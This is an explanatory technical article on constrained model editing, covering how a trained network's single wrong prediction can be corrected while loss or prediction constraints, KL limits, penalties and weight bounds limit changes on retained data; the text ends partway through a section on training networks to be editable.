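# Constrained model editing: correcting one prediction of a trained network while limiting changes on retained data

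## What is model editing, and why is it not enough to train on the wrong example?

Model editing techniques correct a particular wrong output of a trained neural network by changing its weights, the numbers inside the network, without training it again from the start. Changing one output is usually easy, but every weight contributes to many predictions, so a change that corrects one answer can make others worse. Constrained model editing reduces the error on the wrong example while setting explicit limits on how much the network's behaviour may change on other data.

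*ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), from the Austrian data protection association noyb, announces a legal complaint about an ordinary error worth fixing at once. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI refused a request to correct it, saying that correction was not possible. The company could block certain prompts, such as the person's name, but only by filtering everything about that person. A working model editor would correct the date and leave the model's other outputs unchanged.

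Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, posed this as a research problem and proposed a way of training networks so that later edits do less harm. They were motivated by the serious harm a single mistake can cause. They cite Facebook's translation of an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", after which Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it; Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* reproduces the newspaper account. Such an error barely changes average accuracy, which also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Zhong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *GNNs Also Deserve Editing, and They Need It More Than Once*, point out that a self-driving car makes one wrong prediction whether it mistakes a sedan for an SUV or a child for a rabbit.

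### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights, written together as θ. The language models discussed here have from about a hundred million to many billions of weights. Given an input x, the network computes a prediction, usually a probability for each possible answer. An image classifier's possible answers are its classes, and a language model's are the word fragments that could come next.

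The loss measures how bad a prediction is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, at 0.9 it is about 0.1, and at 1 it is zero.

For each weight one can compute how fast the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, g, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step therefore moves the weights the other way:

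θ′ = θ − a·g

where a is a small positive number, the step size. Training consists of a great many such steps, each computed on a small random batch of training examples, so that the average loss over the whole training set falls.

### Retraining, fine-tuning and editing

The most thorough way to correct a mistake is to add the corrected example to the original training data and retrain from scratch. This requires all the data and computation of the original training. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the full training of the language model of the same name at roughly 250,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and €500,000.

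Ordinary fine-tuning continues from the trained weights with gradient steps on a new, smaller dataset. For EngGPT2, fine-tuning and the other stages after the main training took about 4,000 GPU hours, under 2% of the total. Fine-tuning still requires a dataset, and its usual purpose is good average performance on that dataset rather than a specific answer to one question.

An edit may use only one corrected example, perhaps with a sample of older data to show what should stay the same. Each edit takes seconds or less. Sinitsin and colleagues needed under 150 milliseconds per edit on large image classifiers, after a preparatory training run of up to 48 hours on one GPU. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.1 seconds for a small fact-checking model and 18.9 seconds for a question-answering model. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues,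 2025) reports averages between 0.03 and 34 seconds per edit for seven methods on language models with seven or eight billion weights.

Storing a correction outside the network is sometimes simpler than changing the weights. The crudest method is a lookup table that overrides the network on listed inputs, but Sinitsin and colleagues object that it misses paraphrases of those inputs and photographs taken from another angle. Retrieval systems do better, because they search a collection of current facts for each question and give the model the results along with the question. According to *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), such a collection is quick to update but slows every answer, whereas a weight edit takes longer to make but adds no delay afterwards. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) adds that retrieval depends on finding the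 right entry and fitting it into the limited text a model can take in.

An outside store is the natural choice for a service that already searches the web, and for facts that change every week, because most of the extra work is already being done. For example, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man was a convicted murderer, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes. It stopped once it began looking people up online, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, though the false data may remain in the model. Editing makes more sense when the model has to answer without a search, or when the error is in a skill such as classifying images, where there is no fact to look up.

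### What counts as a good edit

The target example is the input to be corrected together with its desired output, and the target loss is the loss on that example. The first aim is success, meaning that the edited network gives the desired output for the target example. Sinitsin and colleagues write this as an inequality in which the log-probability of the network's most probable answer, minus the log-probability of the desired answer, is at most zero. This holds exactly when the desired answer is the most probable one. An edit that corrects a date of birth therefore succeeds once the correct date is more probable than every other date, even if the target loss is still above zero. The success rate, which many papers call reliability or efficacy, is the share of edits that pass this test. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines it in the same way for current language models.

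The second aim is generality, which means that the edit should also correct rewordings and close relatives of the target example. A correction that holds only for one exact wording is of little use. Generality is again measured by a success rate, here over paraphrases. Huang and colleagues used paraphrases made by back-translation, which is translating a sentence into another language and back.

The third aim, locality, is that unrelated inputs keep their old predictions, but papers measure this differently. *HoReN* (2026) compares the outputs of the original and edited models on unrelated prompts, token by token (a token is a word or word fragment), and measures the share that agree, whether or not the original output was correct. Huang and colleagues instead divide accuracy on test data after editing by accuracy before. Zhong and colleagues use drawdown, which is test accuracy before the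 edit minus test accuracy after it, in percentage points. If an edit turns fifty right answers wrong and fifty wrong answers right, the drawdown is zero, while comparing outputs would show a hundred changes. Drawdown can be negative if an edit improves the network's predictions elsewhere.

Generality and locality also require a boundary between the predictions that should change with an edit and those that should not. If an edit changes a person's date of birth, the model's answers about that person's age should change too, but its answer about a sibling's birthday should stay the same. In practice, experimenters set this boundary with a list of paraphrases and a list of unrelated prompts. An edited model can do well on both lists and still behave oddly on prompts that neither list covers.

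### One edit, a batch or a sequence

In single editing, the experimenter makes one correction, measures the result and restores the original network before trying the next. Batch editing makes many corrections in one update. In sequential editing, each correction is applied to the network already changed by the previous ones. This is the closest to how deployed systems are used, because users report mistakes one after another.

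Editing a batch of facts at once is harder than editing a single fact. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared editing methods on a language model with seven billion weights, and locality declined for every method as the batch grew from one fact to a thousand.

Editing a model repeatedly adds the problem that a later edit can undo an earlier one. Huang and colleagues, who formally defined the sequential task, therefore measured success right after each edit and again for all past edits at the end. Plain fine-tuning of all weights on each wrong answer in turn succeeded every time when measured right after the edit. But in runs that averaged about 139 mistakes by a question-answering model, only 43% of the corrections survived to the end, and the model lost about 9% of its original test accuracy. On an easier fact-checking task, with about 63 mistakes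 per run, 83% of the corrections survived and test accuracy hardly changed. Interpreting a success rate from a sequential experiment therefore requires knowing when it was measured. Zhong and colleagues also track the largest drawdown along the way, because a network can collapse and partly recover between two checkpoints.

Long sequences of edits remain hard for some editors designed to handle them. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports that two existing methods, HSE and AlphaEdit, fell to zero on success, generality and locality after 10,000 edits made one at a time on a LLaMA model.

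### How a step on one example changes the others

The damage is visible after a single edit. Sinitsin and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to a test error of 6.3%. They then made 1,000 independent edits, each assigning a random label to one test image by taking up to ten gradient steps on that image alone. The edits succeeded 98.8% of the time and needed between three and four steps on average. An edit also lowered test accuracy by 3.8 points on average, a net loss of about 380 correct answers on the 10,000 test images. Random labels are mostly false, but correcting real mistakes did no less damage in the same paper's experiment with photographs that a pretrained network had misclassified. Edits towards the true class lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points. Networks that operate on graphs can lose far more accuracy.

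The reason is that all inputs pass through the same weights. Let g_t be the gradient of the target loss, and g_o the gradient of the loss on some other example. A gradient step on the target moves the weights by −a·g_t. To first order, the loss on the other example changes by its own gradient times that movement:

change in the other loss ≈ −a (g_o · g_t)

The dot product g_o · g_t multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step also lowers the loss on the other example, and if it is negative, the step raises that loss. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the formula from a Taylor expansion, neglecting terms that grow with the square of the step.

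Suppose a network has only two weights, the target example's loss has gradient (2, −1), and the step size is 0.1. One gradient step lowers the target loss by about 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. The same step raises the loss on an example with gradient (−1, 1) by about 0.3, because the dot product of the two gradients is −3. It lowers the loss on an example with gradient (1, −1) by about 0.3, and to first order it doesn't change the loss on an example with gradient (1, 2), where the dot product is zero.

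Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call a positive dot product transfer and a negative one interference. The dot product is the same whichever example comes first, so two examples that interfere do so in both directions. Riemer and colleagues also connect both effects to weight sharing, since two examples that rely on entirely separate weights have a dot product of zero and can neither help nor harm each other. An editor cannot simply remove sharing, because the overlap that lets an edit damage unrelated answers also lets it carry over to paraphrases of the target.

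The damage on CIFAR-10 fits this account. Sinitsin and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy was on images from the edited image's original class. The network presumably uses its weights in similar ways for different pictures of aeroplanes, so steps that push one of them towards "bird" tend to push the others too.

The formula describes one small step, but an edit must move the weights far enough to change a prediction, and over that distance the terms the formula neglects also matter. The average loss can also hide the effects of an edit. If training has brought it close to a minimum, the gradients of the training examples sum to nearly zero. A small step on the target then leaves the average training loss almost unchanged to first order, even though the losses on individual examples rise or fall, some of them by a lot, and many predictions can change.

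### Many weight settings fix the target

Training only on the wrong example can interfere with predictions on retained data, because the loss on that example is not lowest at the weights that correct it harmlessly. A single example only weakly constrains a very large number of weights, so many different settings can fit it, including some that damage other predictions.

A network with two weights shows why training on the wrong example is not enough. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, but it should be 3. Any two weights that add up to 3 correct this, such as (1, 2), (2, 1) or (−50, 53). All three have the same loss on the target, but they differ on a second input, (1, 0), for which the original output of 1 was correct. The weights (1, 2) preserve that output, while (2, 1) changes it to 2 and (−50, 53) changes it to −50. Gradient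 descent on the target moves both weights equally, because the two input values are equal, and ends at (2, 1), even though (1, 2) would have corrected the target without changing the second output.

Real networks behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, Sinitsin and colleagues compared several rules for turning gradients into steps, each tuned to do as little harm as possible. Two common rules, RMSProp and Adam, both succeeded on every edit, but RMSProp lowered accuracy by 1.77 points and Adam by 19.4. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with eight billion weights on 1,000 factual corrections, trying 160 different places in the model one at a time. Nearly every place gave near-perfect success, but generality and general ability varied a good deal.

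The same paper contains the best evidence that training on wrong examples works better than its reputation suggests. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning did badly in earlier experiments because they trained on each correction until the model had memorised it before moving to the next. When they did this with 1,000 corrections, the model ended up retaining 96% of the newest fifth but only 51% of the oldest fifth. Cycling through all the corrections repeatedly raised overall success from 75% to nearly 100%. However, the model's average score on five standard tests of general ability was still only 39, compared with 57 for the unedited model. Computing each training step from a batch of corrections, instead of a single one, recovered much of that loss.

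With a well-chosen layer added, their method made 3,000 corrections to the LLaMA model with 99% success, while general ability fell from 57.3 to 57.0. On a model with 72 billion weights and 100,000 corrections, success was 99.8% and general ability fell from 64.8 to 62.5. These are strong results for a method with no explicit constraint, so plain fine-tuning, done properly, is the baseline that a constrained editor has to beat.

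This method still does not make it enough to train on one wrong example, because it needs a set of corrections to average over. When a new correction arrives, one must either train again on the accumulated set or wait for a small batch to build up. Five test averages are also a coarse check on locality, for the same reason that drawdown is. Yang and colleagues chose which layer to edit by measuring how much general ability survived edits at each location. They could not have chosen it from the corrections alone, because edits succeeded nearly perfectly at almost every location.

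## What should stay fixed, and how is that written as a constraint?

Many weight settings correct the target example, so an editor needs a second condition to rule out the harmful ones. This condition must be computable on the retained data, which are training examples, or stand-ins for them, on which the edited model should behave as before. It can limit how much the average loss on these data may rise (a loss constraint) or how much the model's outputs on them may change (a prediction constraint).

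### The constrained problem

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training*, use one constraint of each kind. They edit graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers connected by citations. When they trained these networks on a single misclassified item, the target loss fell but the loss on the training data rose sharply. Their remedy starts from the following problem, where θ₀ stands for the weights before the edit and θ for the weights after it:

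minimise L_target(θ)

subject to L_retained(θ) ≤ L_retained(θ₀)

and ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ; θ) − f(xᵢ; θ₀)] ‖² ≤ δ

Here L_target is the target loss and L_retained is the average cross-entropy over n training examples. The network's output f(x; θ) is a list with one number per class, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v. The loss constraint has no tolerance, so L_retained may not rise. The prediction constraint averages the change in output over all the training examples and limits the squared size of that average to δ.

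The prediction constraint is good at ruling out edits that shift predictions the same way across the retained data. Suppose an edit towards "bird" raises the probability of "bird" by 0.1 on every retained photograph and lowers that of "aeroplane" by 0.1. The average changes are then 0.1 and −0.1, and their squares sum to 0.02, so the edit exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 and is ruled out.

Zhu, Rawat and colleagues had earlier proposed a limit on the average loss in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020). They wanted to change some of the facts in a language model and leave the others alone, so their constraint allowed the average loss on the unmodified facts to rise by at most a small constant. One of their datasets has almost 1.3 million training questions, and they judged that enforcing the constraint directly would take too much computation, so they limited how far the weights could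 move instead.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, give a more general version for large language models:

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to d(L_cap(θ), L_cap(θ₀)) ≤ ε

L_edit is the loss on the corrections, and L_cap, the capability loss, is the average loss on reference data that represent the abilities worth keeping. In the language-model experiments, these data are samples of Wikipedia text. The user chooses the distance measure d. If d is the absolute difference, L_cap may not rise or fall by more than the tolerance ε, so the constraint also forbids large improvements. The other choice for d, a Bregman divergence, behaves quite differently and is explained after KL divergence is defined.

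### What averages miss

Suppose two retained examples, A and B, belong to the same class in a two-class problem. Before the edit, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on A and 0.4 on B, so it classifies A correctly and B wrongly. The edit swaps these predictions.

The losses on A and B are 0.11 and 0.92 before the edit and 0.92 and 0.11 after it, so their mean stays at 0.51. The outputs on A change by (−0.5, 0.5) and those on B by (0.5, −0.5), so the average change is zero. Both predictions have flipped, but both constraints of Jiang and colleagues still hold, even with δ = 0, as does the absolute-difference version of the CrispEdit constraint with ε = 0. Drawdown would not reveal such a swap either.

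An exact swap is an artificial case, but larger datasets offer far more ways for changes to cancel. With 10,000 retained images and ten classes, a network outputs 100,000 probabilities, of which 90,000 can vary independently (nine per image, since each image's ten must add up to one). Fixing the average output change and the average loss constrains only ten numbers, nine for the output change and one for the loss, which is too few to determine all 90,000.

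The 2024 prediction constraint fails partly because it averages the changes before squaring them, so opposite changes cancel. Squaring each change before averaging gives 0.5 in the swap example, which exceeds any reasonable tolerance.

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about machine learning in general. A limit on an average does not determine how often individual examples violate it, or by how much. They add that the problem gets worse with several requirements, because each can hold on average even if no region of the data satisfies all of them at once.

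### Limits on subsets and single examples

Dividing the retained data into subsets and constraining the loss on each one makes cancellation harder. Jiang and colleagues do this in a variant called GRE+ because they noticed that the total training loss can stay level or fall while the loss on some subsets rises. They use at most five subsets. If A and B are in different subsets, the swap raises the loss on A's subset and violates its constraint, unless other examples in that subset compensate. If they are in the same subset, the constraint still allows the swap.

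Taken to its limit, this approach gives every retained example its own constraint:

Lᵢ(θ) ≤ Lᵢ(θ₀) + ε for every i

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. With cross-entropy, this means that the correct class must keep at least e^(−ε) times its old probability. With ε = 0.5 that factor is about 0.61. A correct-class probability of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.55 and the prediction stays right, but a probability of 0.6 could fall to 0.36.

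In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) trained whole networks under a similar rule, which capped the loss of every training example at the same fixed value. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has a probability above one half. Compared with ordinary training, their networks had fewer examples with very high losses and only slightly different average performance. This suggests that per-example limits are workable in training, though an editor has much less time and data to satisfy them.

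A per-example limit can also apply to the outputs. The simplest version requires that no class probability on any retained example change by more than τ. This is equivalent to limiting the largest change to τ, so a large change on one example cannot be offset by smaller changes on others. If the top class leads the runner-up by more than 2τ, the prediction cannot flip, because the top class can lose at most τ and any other class can gain at most τ.

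### KL divergence and the no-flip margin

Many papers on language models measure output changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the old model gives the classes probabilities p and the new model gives them probabilities q, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log(p_c / q_c)

with the sum running over the classes c. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. In the swap example it is 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B, so the mean is 0.65, and the two changes add up instead of cancelling.

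A KL divergence has no obvious meaning as a number, but Pinsker's inequality translates it into changes of probability. In the form that Reid (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, gives,

KL(p‖q) ≥ ½V²

where V is the sum of the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. If the KL divergence on an example is at most 0.02, V is at most 0.2. Whatever one class gains the others must lose, so no single class can account for more than half of V, and no class probability moves by more than 0.1. A lead above 0.2 therefore survives. More generally, a lead of m is safe as long as the KL divergence stays below m²/2.

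This bound is close to exact for small changes. For example, a two-class prediction of 0.6 against 0.4 has a lead of 0.2 and becomes a tie at a KL divergence of 0.0201. Reid derives the tightest possible version of the inequality, which matters more for large changes.

The guarantee needs a limit on each example. A limit on the mean is weaker, although it does restrict how many examples can change a lot. If the mean KL divergence over 10,000 retained examples is at most 0.001, the total is at most 10, so at most 500 examples can have a divergence of 0.02 or more. Only those examples can lose a lead above 0.2. But a single example could account for the whole total, and its prediction could then change completely.

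For a language model, the margin applies to one token at a time. A long answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if the margin is large enough at every step, since one different token can change the rest of the text.

The order of p and q in the KL divergence also matters, although Pinsker's inequality holds for both orders. When Sinitsin and colleagues train networks to be easy to edit, they use the mean KL divergence from old to new predictions as the locality term, which is large if an edit removes most of the probability of an answer that the old model favoured. In a fine-tuning example, Boero and colleagues use the divergence from new to old, which is large if the new model favours an answer that the old one had almost excluded.

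On each example, the Bregman divergence in CrispEdit takes the change in the loss and subtracts the change predicted by a straight-line approximation at the old outputs. If the outputs are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the loss is cross-entropy, the correct answer enters the loss only through a linear term. The subtraction removes that term exactly, leaving the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones. This version therefore limits the mean change in predictions, although Ikram and colleagues present it as a limit on capability loss. It doesn't depend on the labels, and it rules out the swap for any ε below 0.65. They chose it because it suits models whose training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, which matters for how they solve the problem.

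Limiting KL divergence on the target example would work against the edit, which is supposed to change that prediction. *KLOD* (2026) therefore leaves out the target token, rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, and preserves those. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the edit raises the third to 0.7. The first two should then share the remaining 0.3 in their old ratio of seven to two, which gives them about 0.23 and 0.07. Without this restriction, the edit could divide the 0.3 between them arbitrarily.

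### Old errors

A prediction constraint keeps the new model close to the old model's outputs, including the wrong ones. In the swap example, the prediction on A changes from right to wrong, and the prediction on B changes from wrong to right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), on replacing an old image classifier with a new one, calls the first change a negative flip and the second a positive flip. A limit on KL divergence forbids both changes, whereas a per-example loss constraint forbids only the change on A.

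Whether the constraint applies to predictions or to loss affects how well an edit generalizes. If a classifier mislabels a group of similar photographs, a good edit to one should correct the rest. If those photographs are in the retained data, a constraint on predictions would preserve their wrong labels. A constraint on loss would let the labels change, but if it applied to the average loss, each correction would also allow the loss to rise on other examples.

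Loss constraints have their own problem with old errors, which is that they can let a network exchange one error for another. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. If that class is "child", the network might give it a probability of 0.4 both before and after the edit, while its top prediction changes from "adult" at 0.5 to "rabbit" at 0.5. The loss would stay the same, but a prediction constraint would forbid the change.

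If labels are available, the prediction constraint can be applied only to examples that the old model got right. Another option is to limit the negative flip rate, which is the share of all retained examples that change from right to wrong. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues, who limited this rate to zero or a small constant when updating a model. They then replaced the limit with a distillation term in the training loss, which trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs. Gradient descent requires some replacement because the number of flips changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient.

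Distillation is more directly linked to prediction constraints. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) showed that training with the old model as teacher is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn, the difference between the old and new models' predictions. According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), distillation reduces churn substantially, but reducing it further limits the new model's performance. This would be expected if the new model keeps the old one's errors along with its right answers. The 2023 paper therefore concentrates on negative flips, which disrupt users most.

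### Tolerances and infeasible problems

In Jiang and colleagues' problem, the unedited weights always satisfy both constraints because they leave the loss and the outputs unchanged. A permitted solution therefore always exists, but the target prediction may still be wrong with that solution.

Constraints on retained outputs can make a correction impossible, as in the two-weight network from the previous section, whose output for the target input (1, 1) should rise from 1 to 3. Suppose the retained inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with outputs 1 and 0. Preserving both outputs exactly fixes both weights, so the target output stays at 1. If each retained output may move by up to τ, the target output can rise to at most 1 + 2τ, so reaching 3 requires a τ of at least 1. For any smaller τ, no algorithm can make the edit, because no weights satisfy both the correction and the constraints.

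One can also make the correction the constraint and minimise the change on retained data. Sinitsin and colleagues require the edit to pass their success test and seek as few changed predictions as possible on a control set. The fine-tuning example from Boero and colleagues has the same structure, with a minimum probability for each new answer. The correction then succeeds whenever the network can represent it, but the damage has no upper limit. Which version is better depends on whether a failed edit or a damaged model would be worse. An editor can also require both the correction and a limit on the change, but then the problem may have no solution.

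Zhu and colleagues limit how far the weights can move. If the limit is very tight, the model hardly changes and accuracy on the modified facts is low. If it is very loose, accuracy on the unmodified facts falls almost to zero. They chose the limit that gave the best average of the two accuracies, which weights them equally however many facts each covers.

Tolerances are easier to choose when they have a direct meaning. A per-example KL limit of 0.02 guarantees that the predicted class stays the same wherever its probability leads the runner-up's by more than 0.2. A limit on the average loss can allow large changes on individual examples. Over 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.01 is a total rise of 100, which is enough for the correct-class probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.09 on 43 examples, even if the loss falls on no others.

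Per-example limits are the most likely to be infeasible, because a single mislabelled or contradictory example can make them impossible to meet. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez and colleagues handle this with slack variables. They raise each example's limit to ε + uᵢ, where the allowance uᵢ is at least zero, and minimise the sum of the squared allowances during training. If the original limits are achievable, every allowance is zero. Boero and colleagues instead penalise the plain sum of the allowances, which tends to relax a few constraints and leave the others intact. This seems attractive for editing, because it would identify the few retained examples that conflict with the correction, some of which may be related to the target and ought to change anyway.

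### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint excludes every weight setting that exceeds the tolerance. A penalty instead adds the unwanted change to the loss:

minimise L_target(θ) + c·R(θ)

where R measures the change on the retained data and c is a fixed coefficient. Any amount of change is then acceptable if it lowers the target loss enough.

For the two-weight network, let the target loss be the squared error, let R be the sum of the squared output changes on the two retained inputs, and set the penalty coefficient c to 18. Minimizing the penalized loss then moves each retained output by 0.1. If the desired target output is 5 instead of 3, the same coefficient moves each retained output by 0.2. A hard limit would keep each change to at most 0.1 in both cases, whereas a fixed penalty lets the retained outputs change more when the correction is larger.

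In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, but none brought the average close to 70%. The smaller ones left it at 54% or below, and the larger ones raised it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it when the average was above. This reached the target for 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed coefficient. They also prove that in some problems no fixed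 coefficient gives the constrained solution, although a suitable one generally exists for convex problems (roughly, those whose losses are bowl-shaped).

An adjustable coefficient can also help detect a constraint that is impossible to satisfy, since this is often why the coefficient never stops growing. However, the adjustment can oscillate, and a fixed penalty is simpler and adequate when the user has a preference but no definite threshold. With either approach, good behaviour on the retained data may not extend to new data.

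Editing papers often state a constraint and then optimise a penalty. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) defines editing with tolerance thresholds but relaxes them into loss terms. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) adds a weighted mean KL divergence, measured on artificial neighbours of the edited fact. Even Jiang and colleagues replace δ with a coefficient when they solve their problem, so the size of the output change depends on tuning. They keep their loss constraint, but only as an approximation that holds for small steps. Ikram and colleagues avoid a penalty mainly to save computation, since it would require repeated passes over the reference data during the edit, and these data usually far outnumber the corrections.

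The table shows what each constraint would bound on the retained data if an editor enforced it exactly. Loss constraints need a correct answer for each example, which in ordinary text is the next token. Prediction constraints need only inputs and the old model's outputs on them.

| Form of constraint | What it bounds | What it still allows | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Net rise in loss over all examples | Damage that improvements elsewhere offset | Inputs with correct answers |
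| Average output change | General drift towards or away from a class | Opposite changes that cancel | Inputs and old outputs |
| Average loss per subset | Net rise in loss within each subset | Offsetting changes inside a subset | Inputs with correct answers, divided into subsets |
| Loss per example | Fall in each correct-class probability, to no less than e^(−ε) of its old value | Flips where the old lead was small; one error replacing another | Inputs with correct answers, and old losses |
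| Largest output change | Every class probability on every example, to within τ | Flips where the old lead was 2τ or less | Inputs and old outputs |
| Mean KL divergence | Average change, and so the number of large changes | Large changes on a few examples | Inputs and old probabilities |
| KL divergence per example, at most 0.02 | Every class probability, to within 0.1 | Flips where the old lead was 0.2 or less | Inputs and old probabilities |
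| Negative flip rate | Share of examples that go from right to wrong | Any change to wrong answers; lower confidence in right ones | Inputs with correct answers, and old predictions |

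## How do penalties, weight limits and trained editors restrain an edit?

Gradient descent lowers a loss and has no built-in way to respect a limit. The standard remedy is the Lagrangian, which adds the amount by which an edit breaks the limit to the loss, with an adjustable weight:

minimise over θ and maximise over λ ≥ 0: L_target(θ) + λ·(R(θ) − m)

Here R(θ) measures the change on the retained data, for example as a mean KL divergence, m is the largest change allowed, and λ is the weight, or multiplier. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on θ, which lowers the whole sum with λ held fixed, and an update that changes λ in proportion to R(θ) − m. So λ rises while R(θ) is above m and falls while it is below m, but never goes below zero. If the user fixes λ by hand, the term λ·m is constant and the method reduces to an ordinary penalty.

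In the two-weight network from the previous section, with a fixed coefficient of 18, each retained output moved by 0.2 when the desired target output was 5. Suppose the sum of the squared changes is limited to 0.02, which corresponds to a change of 0.1 in each output. A coefficient of 18 gives a sum of 0.08, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises until it settles at 38, where each retained output moves by 0.1. The target output then reaches only 1.2 instead of 5, because no weights within the limit can take it further.

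Both updates require R, and computing R exactly means running the network on all the retained data. When Zhu and colleagues changed 32 facts in a language model, the full training set filled about 10,000 batches of 128 examples. Each training step uses one batch, so computing R exactly after every step would have required processing about 10,000 times as much data as the step itself.

Sampling the retained data takes less computation but is less reliable. Zhu and colleagues tried putting equal numbers of modified and unmodified questions in each batch. In a run with 512 modified facts, the model trained on the modified questions ten times but on only about a tenth of the unmodified ones. In preliminary experiments, mixing alone did not stop the model from forgetting unmodified facts.

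A fixed penalty can also make the correction less likely to succeed. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, fine-tuned language models to continue a passage with ten chosen tokens, with and without a KL penalty on samples of other text. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, the penalty cut the rise from 0.195 to 0.026, but the success rate fell from 55% to 40%. On the larger GPT-J, the success rate fell from 80% to 36% and the damage hardly changed. The method also requires the training data for every edit.

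### Limiting how far each weight moves

Zhu and colleagues avoided the cost of checking retained data by limiting the weights instead:

minimise L_edit(θ) subject to |θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ| ≤ δ for every weight j

where L_edit is the average loss on the modified facts. After each training step, the algorithm resets any weight that has moved by more than δ to the edge of its allowed range. This takes almost no computation and no retained data. They also tried limiting the overall length of the weight change, but the per-weight limit gave more stable results.

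Their main experiment used BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights in twelve blocks. They first trained it on questions about 34,039 facts, such as a dancer's birthplace, until it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. They then changed 32 facts by training only the last block. Without a limit on the weight changes, the model learned 82.5% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the unmodified facts fell to 1.1%. With the best limit, it learned 77.8% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the unmodified ones was 43.4%.

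The limit prevented a collapse, but the damage was still large. Accuracy fell by seven points over 34,000 facts, a net loss of about 2,400 correct answers, while the model learned about 25 changes. With 512 changes to the same block, accuracy on the unmodified facts was only 14.7%.

Zhu and colleagues compared values of δ by editing the first block of a BERT-Base model. They had not trained this model on the facts, and it answered 28.9% of the questions correctly before the edits.

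| Largest movement per weight, δ | Accuracy on modified facts | Accuracy on unmodified facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |

The method relies on the loss being continuous, which means that weights close enough to the old ones give nearly the old loss. How close they must be depends on the network and the input. In the two-weight network, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, changing w₁ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01 for the input (1, 0) but by 1 for the input (100, 0). Changing w₂ by any amount affects neither output, yet a limit on the weights restricts both changes equally.

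Small weight changes also add up. Each unit in BERT-Base's main layers takes in 768 or more numbers. If 768 inputs all have size 1 and every weight moves by 0.004 in the direction that raises the unit's output, the output rises by about 3, and later layers can amplify the change. A gradient step tends to produce such coordinated changes because they lower the target loss fastest.

A more refined limit, elastic weight consolidation, restrains important weights more by multiplying each weight's squared movement by an estimate of its importance to earlier training. When Sinitsin and colleagues tested this penalty on CIFAR-10, it lowered the drawdown of their best ordinary editor from 1.77 to 1.24 points, while the success rate fell from 100% to 98.1%. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar importance weighting on BERT and found it no better than the plain limit.

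### Training the network to be editable

Retained data can also be used in advance, in a training phase that prepares for many later edits. The Editable Neural Networks method of Sinitsin and colleagues trains the network itself so that ordinary gradient steps do less damage. It minimises

L_base(θ) + c_edit·max(0, l(θ′)) + c_loc·KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ′)

where L_base is the usual training loss, θ′ is the result of editing θ, and l is the log-probability gap from their success test, which is zero when the edit succeeds. The last term is the mean KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones.

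In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each round of training had four steps:

1. Draw a training image and assign it a random label.
2. Take up to ten gradient steps towards that label, giving θ′.
3. Compute the three terms, using other training images for the KL divergence.
4. Differentiate through the editing steps and adjust θ, the weights from which the edit started.

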